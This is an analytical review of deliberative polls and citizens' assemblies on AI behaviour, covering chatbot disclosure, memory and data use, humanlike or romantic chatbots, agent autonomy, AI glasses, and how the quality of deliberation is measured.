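The output is hard to call anyone's considered judgement when a user may not even know that the deliberation took place. If an agent represents its user perfectly, it reports what the user thought when interviewed, much as an ordinary poll would. If it changes position in response to other agents' arguments, it is predicting how the user would have responded, and nobody has tested those predictions against what users conclude after a real discussion.

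Reading the winning statement could still lead a user to reconsider. Low and colleagues leave this open because the site can't distinguish a user who has changed their mind from one who is correcting the agent's mistake. For now, agents seem more useful for suggesting statements that people could then discuss.

### Reasons and compromises, or private ratings

The main advantage of a shared text is that it can include reasons. One member of Belgium's panel opposed making polluters pay for AI's environmental costs, partly because it is unclear whether the polluter is the user or the developer. The panel's report includes this objection, and a legislator could act on it by defining "polluter". A survey rating would have recorded the member's opposition without the reason for it.

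Writing a text also forces people to settle contradictions. In Taiwan, 85 per cent of participants agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity, and 86 per cent agreed that the government should, so most must have agreed with both. They could do so because they rated the two proposals separately, but an assembly would have had to decide who was responsible for what.

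On the other hand, a text can misrepresent what its authors think. The Belgian members' message on work makes them seem much more anxious about jobs than they were. It lists several dangers, including rising unemployment and lower pay, but in a questionnaire at the end, their average agreement that AI threatens employment was 1.5 out of 5, down from 2.9 at the start. They may have thought that good policy would avert the dangers, or a worried minority may have done most of the writing.

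Agreement in a group is also hard to interpret. A vote to include a message can come from a firm supporter or from a tired member who doesn't want to hold everyone up on the last afternoon. One Belgian member abstained on a message despite agreeing with its content, because he felt he had had little chance to influence the debate. Others may have felt the same but voted yes.

Finally, an assembly's text has no version from before the deliberation, so there is no baseline for measuring how members' views changed. Belgium's questionnaire measured general attitudes to AI and did not cover the nine messages. Organisers could ask members to rate each draft privately before and after the final debate, and publish both sets of ratings with the text. With 40 or 60 people, the averages would be imprecise. A larger deliberative poll could then use the assembly's proposals as its agenda, so participants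 would rate ideas from other members of the public instead of a company's.

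## What participants have concluded about how AI should behave

Deliberative polls on AI have produced hundreds of ratings of particular proposals. The 2023 chatbot forum has the most detailed figures, but they are dated because they concern text-only chatbots. Participants in later forums on newer products, such as agents and AI glasses, reached some similar conclusions.

### Telling people that they are talking to software

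Before the 2023 forum, 33.6 per cent of American participants wanted a chatbot to tell users in every reply that it is a bot. Afterwards, about 19 per cent did. The table, which uses figures from Chang and colleagues, shows the percentage of participants who chose each option before and after deliberating.

| When to tell users | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With every reply | 28 → 27 | 20 → 12 | 22 → 6 | 34 → 19 |
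| Periodically | 19 → 22 | 27 → 35 | 29 → 43 | 27 → 37 |
| At registration | 37 → 43 | 47 → 49 | 39 → 45 | 30 → 39 |
| Never | 12 → 4 | 4 → 3 | 5 → 5 | 6 → 3 |

In Spain and the United States, participants' average answer moved significantly further towards less frequent notices than the control group's did. Support for a notice with every reply also fell among German participants, but their average answer changed no more than the control group's, so deliberation may not have caused the shift. In Brazil, the main change was that support for "never" fell by two thirds, but there too the average answer moved by about the same small amount in both groups.

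By the end of the weekend, more than nine in ten participants in each country wanted some kind of notice. In the 2025 industry-wide forum, participants in India and the United States likewise wanted to know when they were dealing with an AI agent, according to Meta. The most popular option of 2023, a notice at registration, would not reach someone who gets a phone call from another person's agent, because the person called has never registered for it.

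### Memory and personal data

The next two tables show the percentage of participants who favoured each proposal before and after deliberating in 2023. An asterisk means that the change in the average rating differed significantly from the control group's. Where there is no asterisk, opinions may have stayed the same, or they may have changed about as much among people who did not deliberate.

| A chatbot should use | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
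|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past conversations, even if the user is not informed | 42 → 30* | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38* | 44 → 34* |
| Past conversations, if the user is informed | 78 → 78 | 77 → 74 | 73 → 84* | 67 → 75 |
| Past conversations, if the user is informed and can read and delete them | 77 → 83* | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88* | 67 → 78* |
| Online activity | 70 → 65 | 33 → 32 | 57 → 59 | 47 → 43 |
| Online activity, with permission | 84 → 83 | 59 → 58 | 72 → 80 | 68 → 71 |
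| Mainly standardised responses that need no user data | 51 → 61* | 49 → 57 | 53 → 57 | 59 → 65 |

The forum's largest effect was an 11-point fall in Brazilian support for using past conversations without telling the user. Young people seem to account for much of it. Support dropped by about 30 percentage points among Brazilians aged 18 to 24, who made up roughly 16 per cent of the Brazilian sample, and this alone would have lowered the national figure by nearly 5 points. But there were only about 50 people in this age group, so the size of their change is uncertain.

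Deliberation barely changed opinions about online activity. None of the eight effects on the two proposals was significant. Most Brazilians accepted the version that did not mention permission, and acceptance in Germany was still 33 points lower after deliberation.

Some answers appear to conflict. In Brazil, 83 per cent of participants favoured personalisation based on online activity with the user's permission, and 61 per cent wanted chatbots to prioritise responses that need no user data, so at least 44 per cent favoured both. The two answers would be consistent if, as Chang and colleagues suggest, participants accepted the use of data as something a user can switch on, but not as the default.

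The organisers tested this idea more directly in the 2024 agents forum, where participants compared ways for an agent to remember what a user likes. Stanford CDDRL reports that they preferred active choices by the user to a default setting or a single request for consent. In India, support for letting users select and update their data settings rose by 17.9 per cent, the largest increase for any proposal, according to Serban.

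The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which ran the research, says participants supported agents that remember conversations, "especially" with transparency and user controls. Meta, the sponsor, says in *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* that participants supported such agents "as long as" those were in place. A company could cite the forum in support of an agent whose memory users can't control only under Stanford's wording, and even then the support would be weaker than for an agent with transparency and user controls.

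### Human likeness, emotion and romance

Participants did not agree on whether chatbots should seem human, but few wanted them to do so without the user's knowledge.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed | 27 → 24* | 17 → 15 | 18 → 19 | 23 → 19 |
| As humanlike as possible, if the user is informed | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62* | 47 → 52 |
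| Respond to emotional cues, if the user is informed | 64 → 68 | 67 → 76* | 58 → 69* | 55 → 61 |
| Use conversational tactics to draw out the user's deepest feelings, if the user is informed | 64 → 71 | 56 → 56 | 58 → 66 | 57 → 56 |
| Any use that informed users like, including romance | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37* | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |
| Friendly companionship only, no romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78* | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |

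Opinion changed most in Spain. On the more general question of whether chatbots should be humanlike at all, the share of Spanish participants in favour rose from 38 to 54 per cent. Chang and colleagues conclude from this that 16 per cent of Spanish participants changed their minds, but this is a net figure. Opposition fell by 8 points, and a drop in the number with no opinion matches most of the remaining gain. Support in the other three countries stayed below half.

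In Brazil, participants' average rating for a chatbot that responds to emotional cues rose by 0.48, but the control group's rose by 0.49.

After deliberating, 76 per cent of German participants favoured a chatbot that responds to emotional cues, but only 56 per cent favoured one that uses conversational tactics to get people to share their deepest feelings. Both proposals listed the same benefit to the user, so the difference probably reflects unease about the tactics. In Brazil, slightly more participants favoured the second proposal than the first.

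Opinion on romance with chatbots was divided in much the same way in every country. About 37 per cent of participants in each country favoured letting informed users do what they like, including having a romantic relationship with a chatbot, while about three quarters wanted companies to train chatbots to stay friends only. Because these shares add up to more than 100 per cent, at least 9 to 16 per cent of participants, depending on the country, must have supported both. These participants may have wanted ordinary chatbots to decline romance and specialised ones to remain available, but no proposal drew that distinction.

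The German shift towards accepting romance is weak evidence that deliberation made people more liberal, because regression to the mean could explain it. The German shift on the companionship limit is weak evidence for the same reason. The share of Germans who favoured the limit stayed at 78 per cent after deliberation, but their support weakened, which is why that entry has an asterisk.

National averages also hide disagreements between generations. Before deliberating, Americans aged 44 and under were more favourable than older Americans, by about 20 to 40 percentage points, to romantic use, any legal use and help with human relationships. These gaps narrowed only slightly after deliberation. American men were about 20 points more favourable than women to romantic use, both before and after deliberating.

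In 2023 the organisers defined a humanlike chatbot partly by how it writes, so participants might judge one with a realistic voice differently. The 2024 forum covered newer systems and had mixed results. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab says its participants favoured humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues, and Stanford CDDRL adds that they wanted agents to tell users when they did this. Serban found Indian participants more cautious about humanlike interaction and relationships than about personalisation.

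Participants' views on whether chatbots reduce loneliness moved in opposite directions in the two forums. In 2023, agreement that people will feel less lonely with chatbots rose from 44 to 54 per cent in Spain and from 31 to 39 per cent in Germany, with a smaller rise in the United States and almost none in Brazil. In 2024, agreement with a similar statement fell. The countries, products and briefings all differed between the forums, and any of these could explain the opposite results.

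### Offensive answers and keeping to the subject

Opinions about offensive content hardly changed. After deliberating in 2023, between 66 and 73 per cent of participants in each country wanted chatbots to be predictable and inoffensive by default. Support for letting a chatbot offend people was higher for a character that tells jokes (from 45 per cent in Germany to 53 per cent in the United States) than for an assistant (from 33 per cent in Germany to 41 per cent in Spain).

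Only one of the 16 effects on the four proposals about offence was significant. Brazilians became less willing to let all chatbots give offensive answers to users who had been warned. Notice did not win people over on this subject as it did with personal data. Support was between 42 and 51 per cent even with a warning. A warning may have helped less here because it protects users, who can then stop using the chatbot, but not the people a joke is about.

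In Germany, about 60 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women favoured allowing offensive answers, and the gap hardly narrowed during the weekend. A company that followed the German average would therefore set a rule that most men would find too strict and most women too lax. Letting users choose their own setting might suit both groups better, and about seven in ten participants in Germany wanted users to control how predictable a chatbot is.

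Participants agreed more about chatbots that provide information. In every country, between 74.8 and 75.8 per cent said these chatbots should give consistent, predictable responses rather than edgy ones. The average rating rose significantly relative to the control group's only in Germany, where much of the difference came from a fall in the control group's rating.

Many participants also wanted chatbots to stay within their intended role. American support for stopping a chatbot with an entertaining personality from answering questions on other subjects rose from 43 to 58 per cent. The average rating rose by 0.58, compared with 0.30 in the control group, but the difference between the two was not significant. Support in Spain also rose by 15 points, and there the change exceeded the control group's. For chatbots that perform a particular task, support for such a limit ranged from 52 per cent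 in Brazil to 68 per cent in the United States.

### Sources and perspectives

In all four countries, most participants approved of each kind of source the organisers offered. Among Germans, who were the most selective, 84 per cent approved of peer-reviewed science or major press outlets and 84 per cent approved of global authorities such as the World Health Organization, but only 51 per cent approved of national organisations. Americans approved of all three at similar rates, between 59 and 65 per cent. Their support for peer-reviewed and press sources rose from 57 to 65 per cent, a change that differed significantly from the control group's.

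Support for having chatbots present the perspectives of international organisations, even when these conflict with local or national ones, fell from 70 to 62 per cent in Brazil and rose from 47 to 55 per cent in Spain. Both changes differed significantly from those in the control groups, so more information can move opinion in different directions in different countries.

Chang and colleagues concluded that human rights mattered more to participants than whether a source was local or international, but this fits Brazil less well than Germany. At the start, 53 per cent of Brazilians favoured using national organisations' perspectives unless they conflicted with human rights, and almost the same share favoured using them regardless. After the weekend, support for the two proposals differed by 18 points, compared with 40 in Germany. But neither change in Brazil differed significantly from the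 control group's.

Of this group of proposals, Brazilians most supported having chatbots present the perspectives of the country that created them (77 per cent). For a Brazilian using an American product, that would mean American perspectives. It is unclear whether participants understood it that way, especially as 62 per cent also wanted chatbots to cite local media and national guidance even if this contradicted the maker's values. Support for this second proposal ranged from 62 to 75 per cent across the four countries, and deliberation did not significantly change it in any of them.

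### What agents may do without asking

AI agents can spend money or send messages, so the main question is how far they should act alone. In the 2025 industry-wide forum, participants favoured using agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that they were more open to higher-risk uses if there were safeguards for privacy or user control, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent finalises an action.

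The lab's announcement and Meta's summary give these findings without percentages, so "cautious" could describe a small majority or a large one. They also don't define what counts as final. An agent arranging a trip might ask before it pays for the flight, but by then it may already have sent the user's passport details to several airlines. Someone who worries about privacy would want the agent to ask before sending those details, even if asking before payment is enough for someone who worries about money.

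Participants in the 2024 agents forum had similar concerns. Stanford CDDRL says they were less comfortable with agents that complete tasks alone if users can't see what the agents are doing. They did not object to active agents in general, and became less likely to agree that proactive agents are intrusive. They also wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before answering. Support for agents that prompt their users grew significantly in India.

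Participants in the 2024 forum preferred agents tailored to a culture or region to standardised ones. Participants in the 2025 forum also considered how an agent should learn which cultural norms apply, and those in both countries preferred it to ask the user rather than infer the answer from location or language. An agent helping someone in Delhi plan a wedding, for example, could easily guess the person's religion or diet wrongly from their location or language. Asking takes longer, but participants seem to have found the delay acceptable.

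Alice Siu of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has announced a 2026 industry-wide forum with more companies and a broader agenda. The lab's page for a July 2026 symposium, *Understanding AI Adoption*, lists the 2025 industry-wide forum but no results from a later one.

### AI glasses and the people nearby

The American participants in the November 2025 forum on AI glasses wanted the wearer to stay in charge. Support rose from 73 to 86 per cent for glasses that capture only when the wearer directs them to. Opposition rose from 55 to 73 per cent for glasses that decide for themselves when to capture. In the discussions, people made exceptions for emergencies and for disabled users, who might otherwise have to grant permission constantly. Glasses that ask permission each time had 46 per cent support, and their average rating did not change.

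Opinions about who should make the rules varied by place. The table shows the percentage of Americans in favour before and after deliberating, based on figures from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab.

| Who should decide how people use AI glasses | In public | At work or school | In private |
|---|---|---|---|
| People themselves, based on social norms | 59 → 68 | 47 → 49 | 70 → 84 |
| The workplace or school | – | 63 → 80 | – |
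| Companies | 23 → 24 | 23 → 34 | 15 → 15 |
| Governments | 32 → 39 | 30 → 36 | 15 → 15 |
| The AI assistant on the glasses | 22 → 20 | 16 → 19 | 16 → 16 |
| Nobody: there should be no rules | 36 → 24 | 27 → 17 | 47 → 45 |

For public places, 68 per cent wanted people to decide for themselves, yet 65 per cent opposed having no rules. Many participants evidently thought of social norms as a kind of rule. They also distrusted the government's motives and competence and doubted that it could enforce a law. At school, by contrast, both the danger of cheating and the authority to deal with it were obvious.

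The lab compared these participants with a control group only before the event and did not subtract the control group's change from theirs. The larger shifts would probably remain after subtracting it. The average rating for letting workplaces and schools decide rose by 1.3 points, and the ratings for having no rules in public or at work each fell by more than a point. In 2023, no control group's average rating of any proposal moved by more than 0.6 points. The 0.6-point rise for control by the wearer is less certain.

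Some participants questioned the value of the glasses. After deliberating, 36 per cent agreed that wearing them would help them do what they want in daily life. Participants in India also strongly supported user control but differed from the Americans on the role of governments and institutions, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*.

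### When an authority or employer uses AI

The October 2025 deliberation on Colorado's AI law covered consumer rights, the legal responsibilities of developers and deployers, and the use of algorithms to assess tenants and job applicants. Unlike chatbot users, who can usually stop using the product, tenants and applicants may have no say in whether an algorithm assesses them. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compared the 202 national participants with 273 controls and publishes the ratings in a separate final report.

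The clearest result on public authorities comes from the Norwegian poll of 2022, in which Arnesen and colleagues found that support rose for using AI in decisions about where to settle refugees, in a welfare-to-work programme and in granting parole. These decisions can greatly affect someone's life, so the rise contrasts with the caution about medicine and finance in the 2025 forum.

The two results can both be true. The Norwegian result shows how support for particular public uses changed, while the reports on the 2025 forum describe which tasks participants preferred at the end. Support for agents in medicine could have risen during the 2025 forum and still remained low. Norwegians may also trust their authorities more than Americans or Indians trust a company's agent, though no forum has put the same proposals to all three groups.

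### How much notice and consent matter

For each of four subjects, the 2023 forum included two versions of a proposal, one with a condition of notice or consent and one without. The table shows how much more support the version with the condition received, in percentage points, before and after deliberation. For help with human relationships, the condition was that the other person should know about the AI.

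| Practice | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using past conversations | 36 → 47 | 43 → 50 | 28 → 47 | 24 → 41 |
| Using online activity | 14 → 18 | 26 → 26 | 15 → 21 | 21 → 27 |
| Being as humanlike as possible | 26 → 40 | 36 → 43 | 28 → 43 | 24 → 33 |
| Helping with human relationships | 21 → 28 | 43 → 43 | 37 → 36 | 25 → 26 |

Participants clearly cared about notice and consent before the briefing. Their preference for them then grew in 13 of the 16 comparisons, stayed about the same in two and narrowed slightly in one. Some of the growth may come from people who had no opinion at first, and the figures do not subtract changes in the control groups. But participants in 2024 again found help with relationships more acceptable if the other person knew, and the same preference appeared in both November 2025 forums.

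This is the most consistent conclusion from the company forums, which have covered nine countries, but it is also the one their design makes easiest to reach. Stanford organised all of the forums, and the proposals often mentioned a safeguard without mentioning the time or inconvenience it would involve. The 2023 question about how often a chatbot should disclose that it is a bot was an exception, because a notice with every reply is an obvious nuisance, and many participants settled for fewer notices. Companies can reasonably conclude that people want to be informed and to have a choice, but not that they want a pop-up for every decision.

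### Differences between countries

Brazilians began the 2023 forum with some of the most permissive views and often became more cautious. Five of the seven significant effects on their views were falls in support, including support for humanlike chatbots that do not inform the user, offensive answers and secret help with relationships. Spanish participants became more favourable to humanlike chatbots and to the use of past conversations if users are informed, but they also became more cautious in one respect, with greater support for keeping chatbots within their intended role.

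General attitudes to AI differed even more. The Stanford lab asked participants in three forums whether AI had a positive impact on their lives. In 2024, 89 per cent of Nigerian participants and 88 per cent of Turkish participants said yes after deliberating, up from 77 and 76 per cent. In South Africa the figure was 64 per cent and had hardly changed. Participants who already benefit from AI may be more willing to let an agent remember things or act for them, so results from one country do not reliably predict results in another.

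The results may also be a poor guide to the same country's later views. In 2023, 50 per cent of American participants thought, before deliberating, that AI had a positive impact on their lives. In 2025, only 38 per cent did. Deliberation raised that to 47 per cent, still below the 2023 starting figure. The two samples contained different people, so part of the drop may be chance, but companies should not assume that Americans would still give the answers they gave in 2023.

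## What deliberation does to the quality of opinions

By the end of the 2023 chatbot forum, fewer Brazilian participants wanted chatbots to use past conversations without telling the user. A privacy campaigner would call this an improvement, but a company that sells personalised services might call it a mistake. To judge whether deliberation improves opinions, researchers need standards that don't depend on which answer people reach. The table lists five, with a way to measure each and the subjects of some of the main studies.

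| Standard | Possible measure | Subjects studied |
|---|---|---|
| People know more | Factual questions before and after | AI chatbots, natural gas |
| Fewer answers are empty | Share of "don't know" answers | AI chatbots |
| Reasons support the opinion | Scores for how well speakers justify their views | Climate, voting systems, American policy |
| Preferences hang together | Share of people whose rankings fit a common scale | Local and national policy |
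| The discussion is fair | Whether people drift towards the views of advantaged members | Natural gas, AI chatbots |

### Knowledge

Chang and colleagues asked participants five factual questions before and after the 2023 forum. The briefing contained all the answers. The table shows the percentage of participants who answered correctly.

| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
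| A way of using chatbots | 40 → 45 | 40 → 45 | 60 → 63 | 69 → 76 |
| Challenges of using them | 23 → 26 | 31 → 43 | 33 → 47 | 51 → 63 |
| How they work | 38 → 37 | 44 → 49 | 41 → 47 | 30 → 37 |
| What hallucinations are | 25 → 33 | 40 → 60 | 29 → 46 | 34 → 50 |
| What data language models train on | 23 → 27 | 28 → 41 | 13 → 21 | 20 → 24 |

Across the five questions, the average gain was 11 percentage points in Germany, 9 in Spain and the United States, and 4 in Brazil. Participants learned most about hallucinations, which are false statements that a chatbot presents as fact. These gains were calculated without subtracting any change in the control group, so the event may not have caused all of them.

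On the questions with a single right answer, participants gave more correct answers where they gave fewer "don't know" answers. Chang and colleagues infer that participants were mostly learning something new rather than giving up a false belief. After the weekend, the average American participant still answered only half of the questions correctly, and the average Brazilian a third.

*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues) reports that in earlier deliberative polls on other subjects, the people who knew most by the end also tended to change their views most. The 2023 forum shows no such pattern between countries. Brazilians learned least but had the forum's largest change of opinion. The knowledge questions were mainly about how chatbots work and what people use them for, which may matter little to someone deciding whether a company should use their conversations.

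### Fewer "don't know" answers

Across all the questions, "don't know" answers became less common among participants but not in the control group, so the event probably caused much of the fall. One proposal in 2023 was that chatbots meant for amusement should favour edgy replies over inoffensive ones. On that proposal, "don't know" answers fell from 19.2 to 5.3 per cent among German participants, from 18.1 to 10.4 per cent in the United States and from 10.3 to 3.4 per cent in Spain, but stayed at 6.1 per cent in Brazil.

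The German answers also show why this measure is hard to interpret. "Don't know" answers fell by 13.9 points, while ratings in the middle of the scale rose by 7.5, support by 5.4 and opposition by 1.1. A middle rating can come from someone who sees good arguments on both sides, or from someone who still has no view but feels they should give one after a weekend of deliberation. Asking people how certain they are, or asking the same question again later, would help tell the two apart.

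People who form an opinion for the first time can also appear to have changed their minds. Among Americans, support for keeping entertaining chatbots to their subject rose by 15.6 points while "don't know" answers fell by 10.6 points, so much of the new support may have come from people who had no opinion before.

### Reasons and preferences that fit together

If someone says that privacy matters most to them, their ratings should reflect it. Farrar and colleagues suspect that deliberation strengthens this kind of link between people's attitudes and their values or interests. Researchers could test this by checking whether stated values predict ratings better after the event than before. The main report on the 2023 forum does not include this test, and it leaves participants' arguments for later reports to cover.

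There is more evidence on whether preferences are coherent. One measure is based on the idea that people often agree on how the options are ordered along a scale, even when they disagree about which is best. For example, three of the options for telling users that they are talking to a chatbot can be ordered by frequency: with every reply, periodically, or only at registration. Someone who most wants a notice with every reply would normally rank "periodically" second. If they rank it last, they must be considering something other than frequency.

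Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. In a large group a few people nearly always break the pattern, so researchers measure how close the group comes:

*S = m / n*

Here *n* is the number of people and *m* is the size of the largest group whose rankings all fit the same line. If 85 out of 100 people fit, S is 0.85. When S is high, majorities are less likely to contradict each other, which is the problem the Schulze method handles.

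In earlier deliberative polls, S generally rose, and the participants who knew most at the end accounted for most of the rise. None of these polls was about AI. The 2023 forum asked participants for a single choice on disclosure, so S can't be calculated for that question. Future forums could easily ask participants to rank the options.

A rise in S does not prove that people thought independently. Farrar and colleagues accept that participants may adopt an ordering conventional among political elites. A briefing that lists the options from most to least frequent could have the same effect.

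### Scoring what people say

The measures so far use only surveys. The Discourse Quality Index, which Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003 for parliamentary debates, scores the discussion itself. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adapted it for online chat. This version scores each relevant message on seven dimensions, including how well the speaker justifies a view, and adds up the scores. The examples in this table are invented.

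| Score | Justification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | "Chatbots should not store conversations." |
| 1 | A reason with no clear link to the view | "They should not store them. Think of privacy." |
| 2 | One complete argument | "They should not store them, because people mention illnesses and a leak could cost someone a job." |
| 3 | Two complete arguments | The same, plus "and people who fear a leak will stop asking for help they need." |

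The other dimensions cover whether the speaker responds to other people, appeals to the common good, looks for a compromise, and respects the groups affected, other people's proposals and opposing arguments.

Some of the index's scoring rules are debatable. A message scores 0 for respect towards opposing arguments if it ignores them and 1 if it insults them. It also scores 0 if nobody has made an opposing argument, so a group that agrees from the start will tend to score lower even if its members reason well. The index also rewards compromise, which a citizens' assembly needs more than a deliberative poll does.

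Scoring transcripts by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models. Gelauff and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 30 contributions to a 2021 deliberation about climate change and voting systems on the Stanford platform. The model and eight research assistants rated each contribution from 1 to 5 on whether it gave examples, introduced new ideas, built on earlier remarks and was likely to improve the discussion that followed. The researchers used these criteria instead of the Discourse Quality Index.

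The research assistants often disagreed with each other. To measure their agreement, Gelauff and colleagues compared the variance of their ratings with the variance that random ratings would have:

*agreement = 1 − (average variance of the ratings of each contribution) / (variance of random ratings)*

Agreement between raters was 0.45 for new ideas, 0.50 for improving the discussion, 0.52 for examples and 0.61 for building on earlier remarks. A value of 0.5 means that the ratings of a typical contribution had a variance of 1, half that of random ratings on a five-point scale, so they usually differed from their average by about a point. No scoring method can be very accurate when people agree so little on the right score.

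| The contribution | GPT-4's average | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| Gives examples or anecdotes | 2.50 | 3.14 |
| Introduces new ideas | 2.93 | 3.35 |
| Builds on earlier remarks | 4.03 | 3.79 |
| Is likely to improve the discussion | 4.10 | 3.79 |

GPT-4 was too strict on examples and new ideas, and too generous on the other two criteria. Even so, its ratings were closer to the average of the other raters than any single research assistant's were. Groups of three research assistants did better than the model on all four criteria.

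If the model underrates everyone by the same amount, its errors cancel out when researchers compare rooms, but it might underrate some speakers more than others. On 15 example contributions from men and 15 from women, GPT-4's ratings were lower than the human raters' by 0.77 points for men and 0.51 points for women. With so few examples, the difference may be due to chance. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may do better.

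A high-scoring discussion does not guarantee better opinions either. Gelauff and colleagues leave it to future research to study how the quality of a discussion relates to changes in opinion.

### Reading, reflecting and talking

If the briefing accounted for most of a deliberative poll's effect on opinions, organisers could save money by posting it to people and skipping the event.

A well-known study of citizens' juries suggests that formal discussion matters less than it seems. According to Li and colleagues' summary of Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), jurors' attitudes shifted more while they gathered information and reflected individually than during the formal discussions.

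In 2002, Farrar and colleagues ran an experiment in which 133 residents of New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns spent a weekend on two local issues: whether to expand the airport, and whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses. On Saturday morning, half of the groups discussed the airport and the other half discussed revenue-sharing. Everyone then answered questions on both issues. All the participants had received the briefing and had time to think about it, so any difference between the two halves at this point came from the morning's session.

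The morning's session accounted for most of the change of opinion on revenue-sharing, as participants moved towards voluntary or state-encouraged schemes. It had a smaller effect on opinions about the airport. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* suggests this is because the airport was a far more prominent issue that people had already discussed. If so, discussion should matter more for questions few people have ever argued about, such as how an AI agent's memory should work. But this evidence comes from only two local issues, so the pattern may not hold more generally.

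*Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger experiment, with about 2,000 adults in Tanzania after the country discovered natural gas. Some were invited only to watch a film about gas policy, and others to watch the same film and then attend a two-day deliberative poll. Both groups learned about the same amount, but only those who deliberated changed their opinions measurably. They became more favourable to independent oversight of gas revenue and less favourable to paying it out to households in cash.

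This is strong evidence that facts alone may not be enough to change opinions. It only partly conflicts with Goodin and Niemeyer's result, because watching a film takes less effort than gathering information and reflecting on it. Sandefur and colleagues attribute the effect to deliberation itself, but the deliberative poll included sessions with experts as well as small-group discussions. So did the Saturday morning session in New Haven. Neither experiment can show how much people's opinions would have changed if they had talked only to each other.

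The experiment by Li and colleagues had no experts and tested whether reflecting before a discussion improves it. The final sample was 1,173 Americans, recruited online and placed in 391 groups of three. Each group considered one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people to work to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting the police use live facial recognition. Only the last policy concerns AI, and the main results combine all three.

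Participants read a short briefing and rated the policy. They then spent seven minutes in one of three ways:

- 128 groups talked individually to a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason;
- 132 groups answered similar questions in writing, without help;
- 131 groups watched an unrelated video.

Each group of three then discussed the policy in a text chat for ten minutes. The chatbot had instructions not to argue for or against the policy and not to praise anyone's position. It could not search the web, and if someone asked for a fact, it suggested they look it up.

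The groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*) higher on the Discourse Quality Index than those that had watched the video. This means that about 62 per cent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The chatbot groups also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the groups that had reflected in writing. The writing and video groups scored almost the same (a difference of 0.05).

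The benefit seemed to come from groups whose members disagreed at the start, where the effect was 0.38 standard deviations compared with the video. The effect was close to zero in groups that leaned one way, but there were only 88 of these, and the results are uncertain enough that the true effect could be the same in both kinds of group.

Google's language model Gemma scored the messages, and Li and colleagues asked people to score a sample of 108 as well. On the 89 messages that both Gemma and the human scorers rated as relevant, the correlation between their total scores was 0.70. For respect towards the groups affected by a policy, the correlation was only 0.05, partly because most messages got the same score. Gemma also ran the chatbot, so it may have given higher scores to the style of reasoning the chatbot had encouraged. A second Google model gave the study's groups similar scores,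 which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

The chatbot affected when people changed their ratings more than how much they changed them. In the seven minutes before the discussion, ratings on the seven-point scale changed by an average of 0.42 points with the chatbot, 0.30 with written reflection and 0.24 with the video. The video groups then changed more during the discussion. By the end, the total change was nearly the same in all three conditions, between 0.73 and 0.79 points.

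People who had tried to explain the policy in writing on their own rated their understanding of it lower than those who had watched the video, probably because they had noticed gaps in their knowledge. Their positions also became slightly more extreme, although this was one of many secondary comparisons and could be due to chance.

Organisers of a video forum could try the same preparation cheaply. The chatbot in the 2025 forum on AI glasses answered questions about the briefing, and organisers could have it ask participants questions too. It is uncertain whether larger groups that speak aloud, have a longer briefing and spend a whole weekend on the subject would still benefit.

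### Do groups drift to extremes?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein predicted in 2002 that deliberation would push groups further in the direction they already leaned. If most people in a room mildly dislike romantic chatbots, they will mostly hear arguments against them, and may end up disliking them strongly. Li and colleagues found that the range of opinions narrowed in all three conditions, most of all the chatbot one. This is little evidence for or against Sunstein's prediction, because members' views can converge while the group as a whole moves further in its original direction.

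The Tanzanian experiment provides a better test. Sandefur and colleagues randomly assigned people to groups of about fifteen, so by chance some groups began with a majority for a policy and others with a majority against it. Sunstein's prediction implies that these groups should have moved further apart, but a group's initial majority had no detectable effect on how its members' opinions changed. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) also describes a pattern of persuasion in small groups, based on a large randomised experiment. In America in One Room, a deliberative poll, Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on many of the issues that divided them most.

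The 2023 chatbot forum is less reassuring. Chang and colleagues report 28 significant effects on ratings from 0 to 10, leaving out the multiple-choice question on disclosure. In 20 of these, deliberation moved the average further from the midpoint in the direction participants already leaned. For example, Spanish participants' average support for humanlike chatbots, if the user is informed, rose from 5.4 to 6.3. Three of the eight effects in the opposite direction were on the use of past conversations without notice, where participants had started almost exactly in the middle.

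Sunstein's prediction would explain this pattern, but so would good arguments in the briefing that every room received. The averages can't distinguish these explanations, because random assignment gave most rooms roughly the same lean as their country. The shifts were also modest, at about a point or less, so few brought a country close to an extreme. Stanford could tell the two explanations apart by repeating the Tanzanian test, comparing rooms that happened to start above and below their country's average on the same proposal.

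### Do advantaged people dominate?

Critics of deliberation have long worried that men, richer people and the better educated will impose their views. Sandefur and colleagues also used the random groups in Tanzania to test this. Participants did not move towards the initial views of the men in their group, any identifiable social class or the person running the discussion.

The experts may still have influenced participants. As support for cash payments fell, participants' views moved closer to those of Tanzanian policy elites, whom the researchers had surveyed separately. But participants wanted to spend the gas revenue rather than save it, contrary to much economic advice, and they opposed fuel subsidies more strongly than the elites did.

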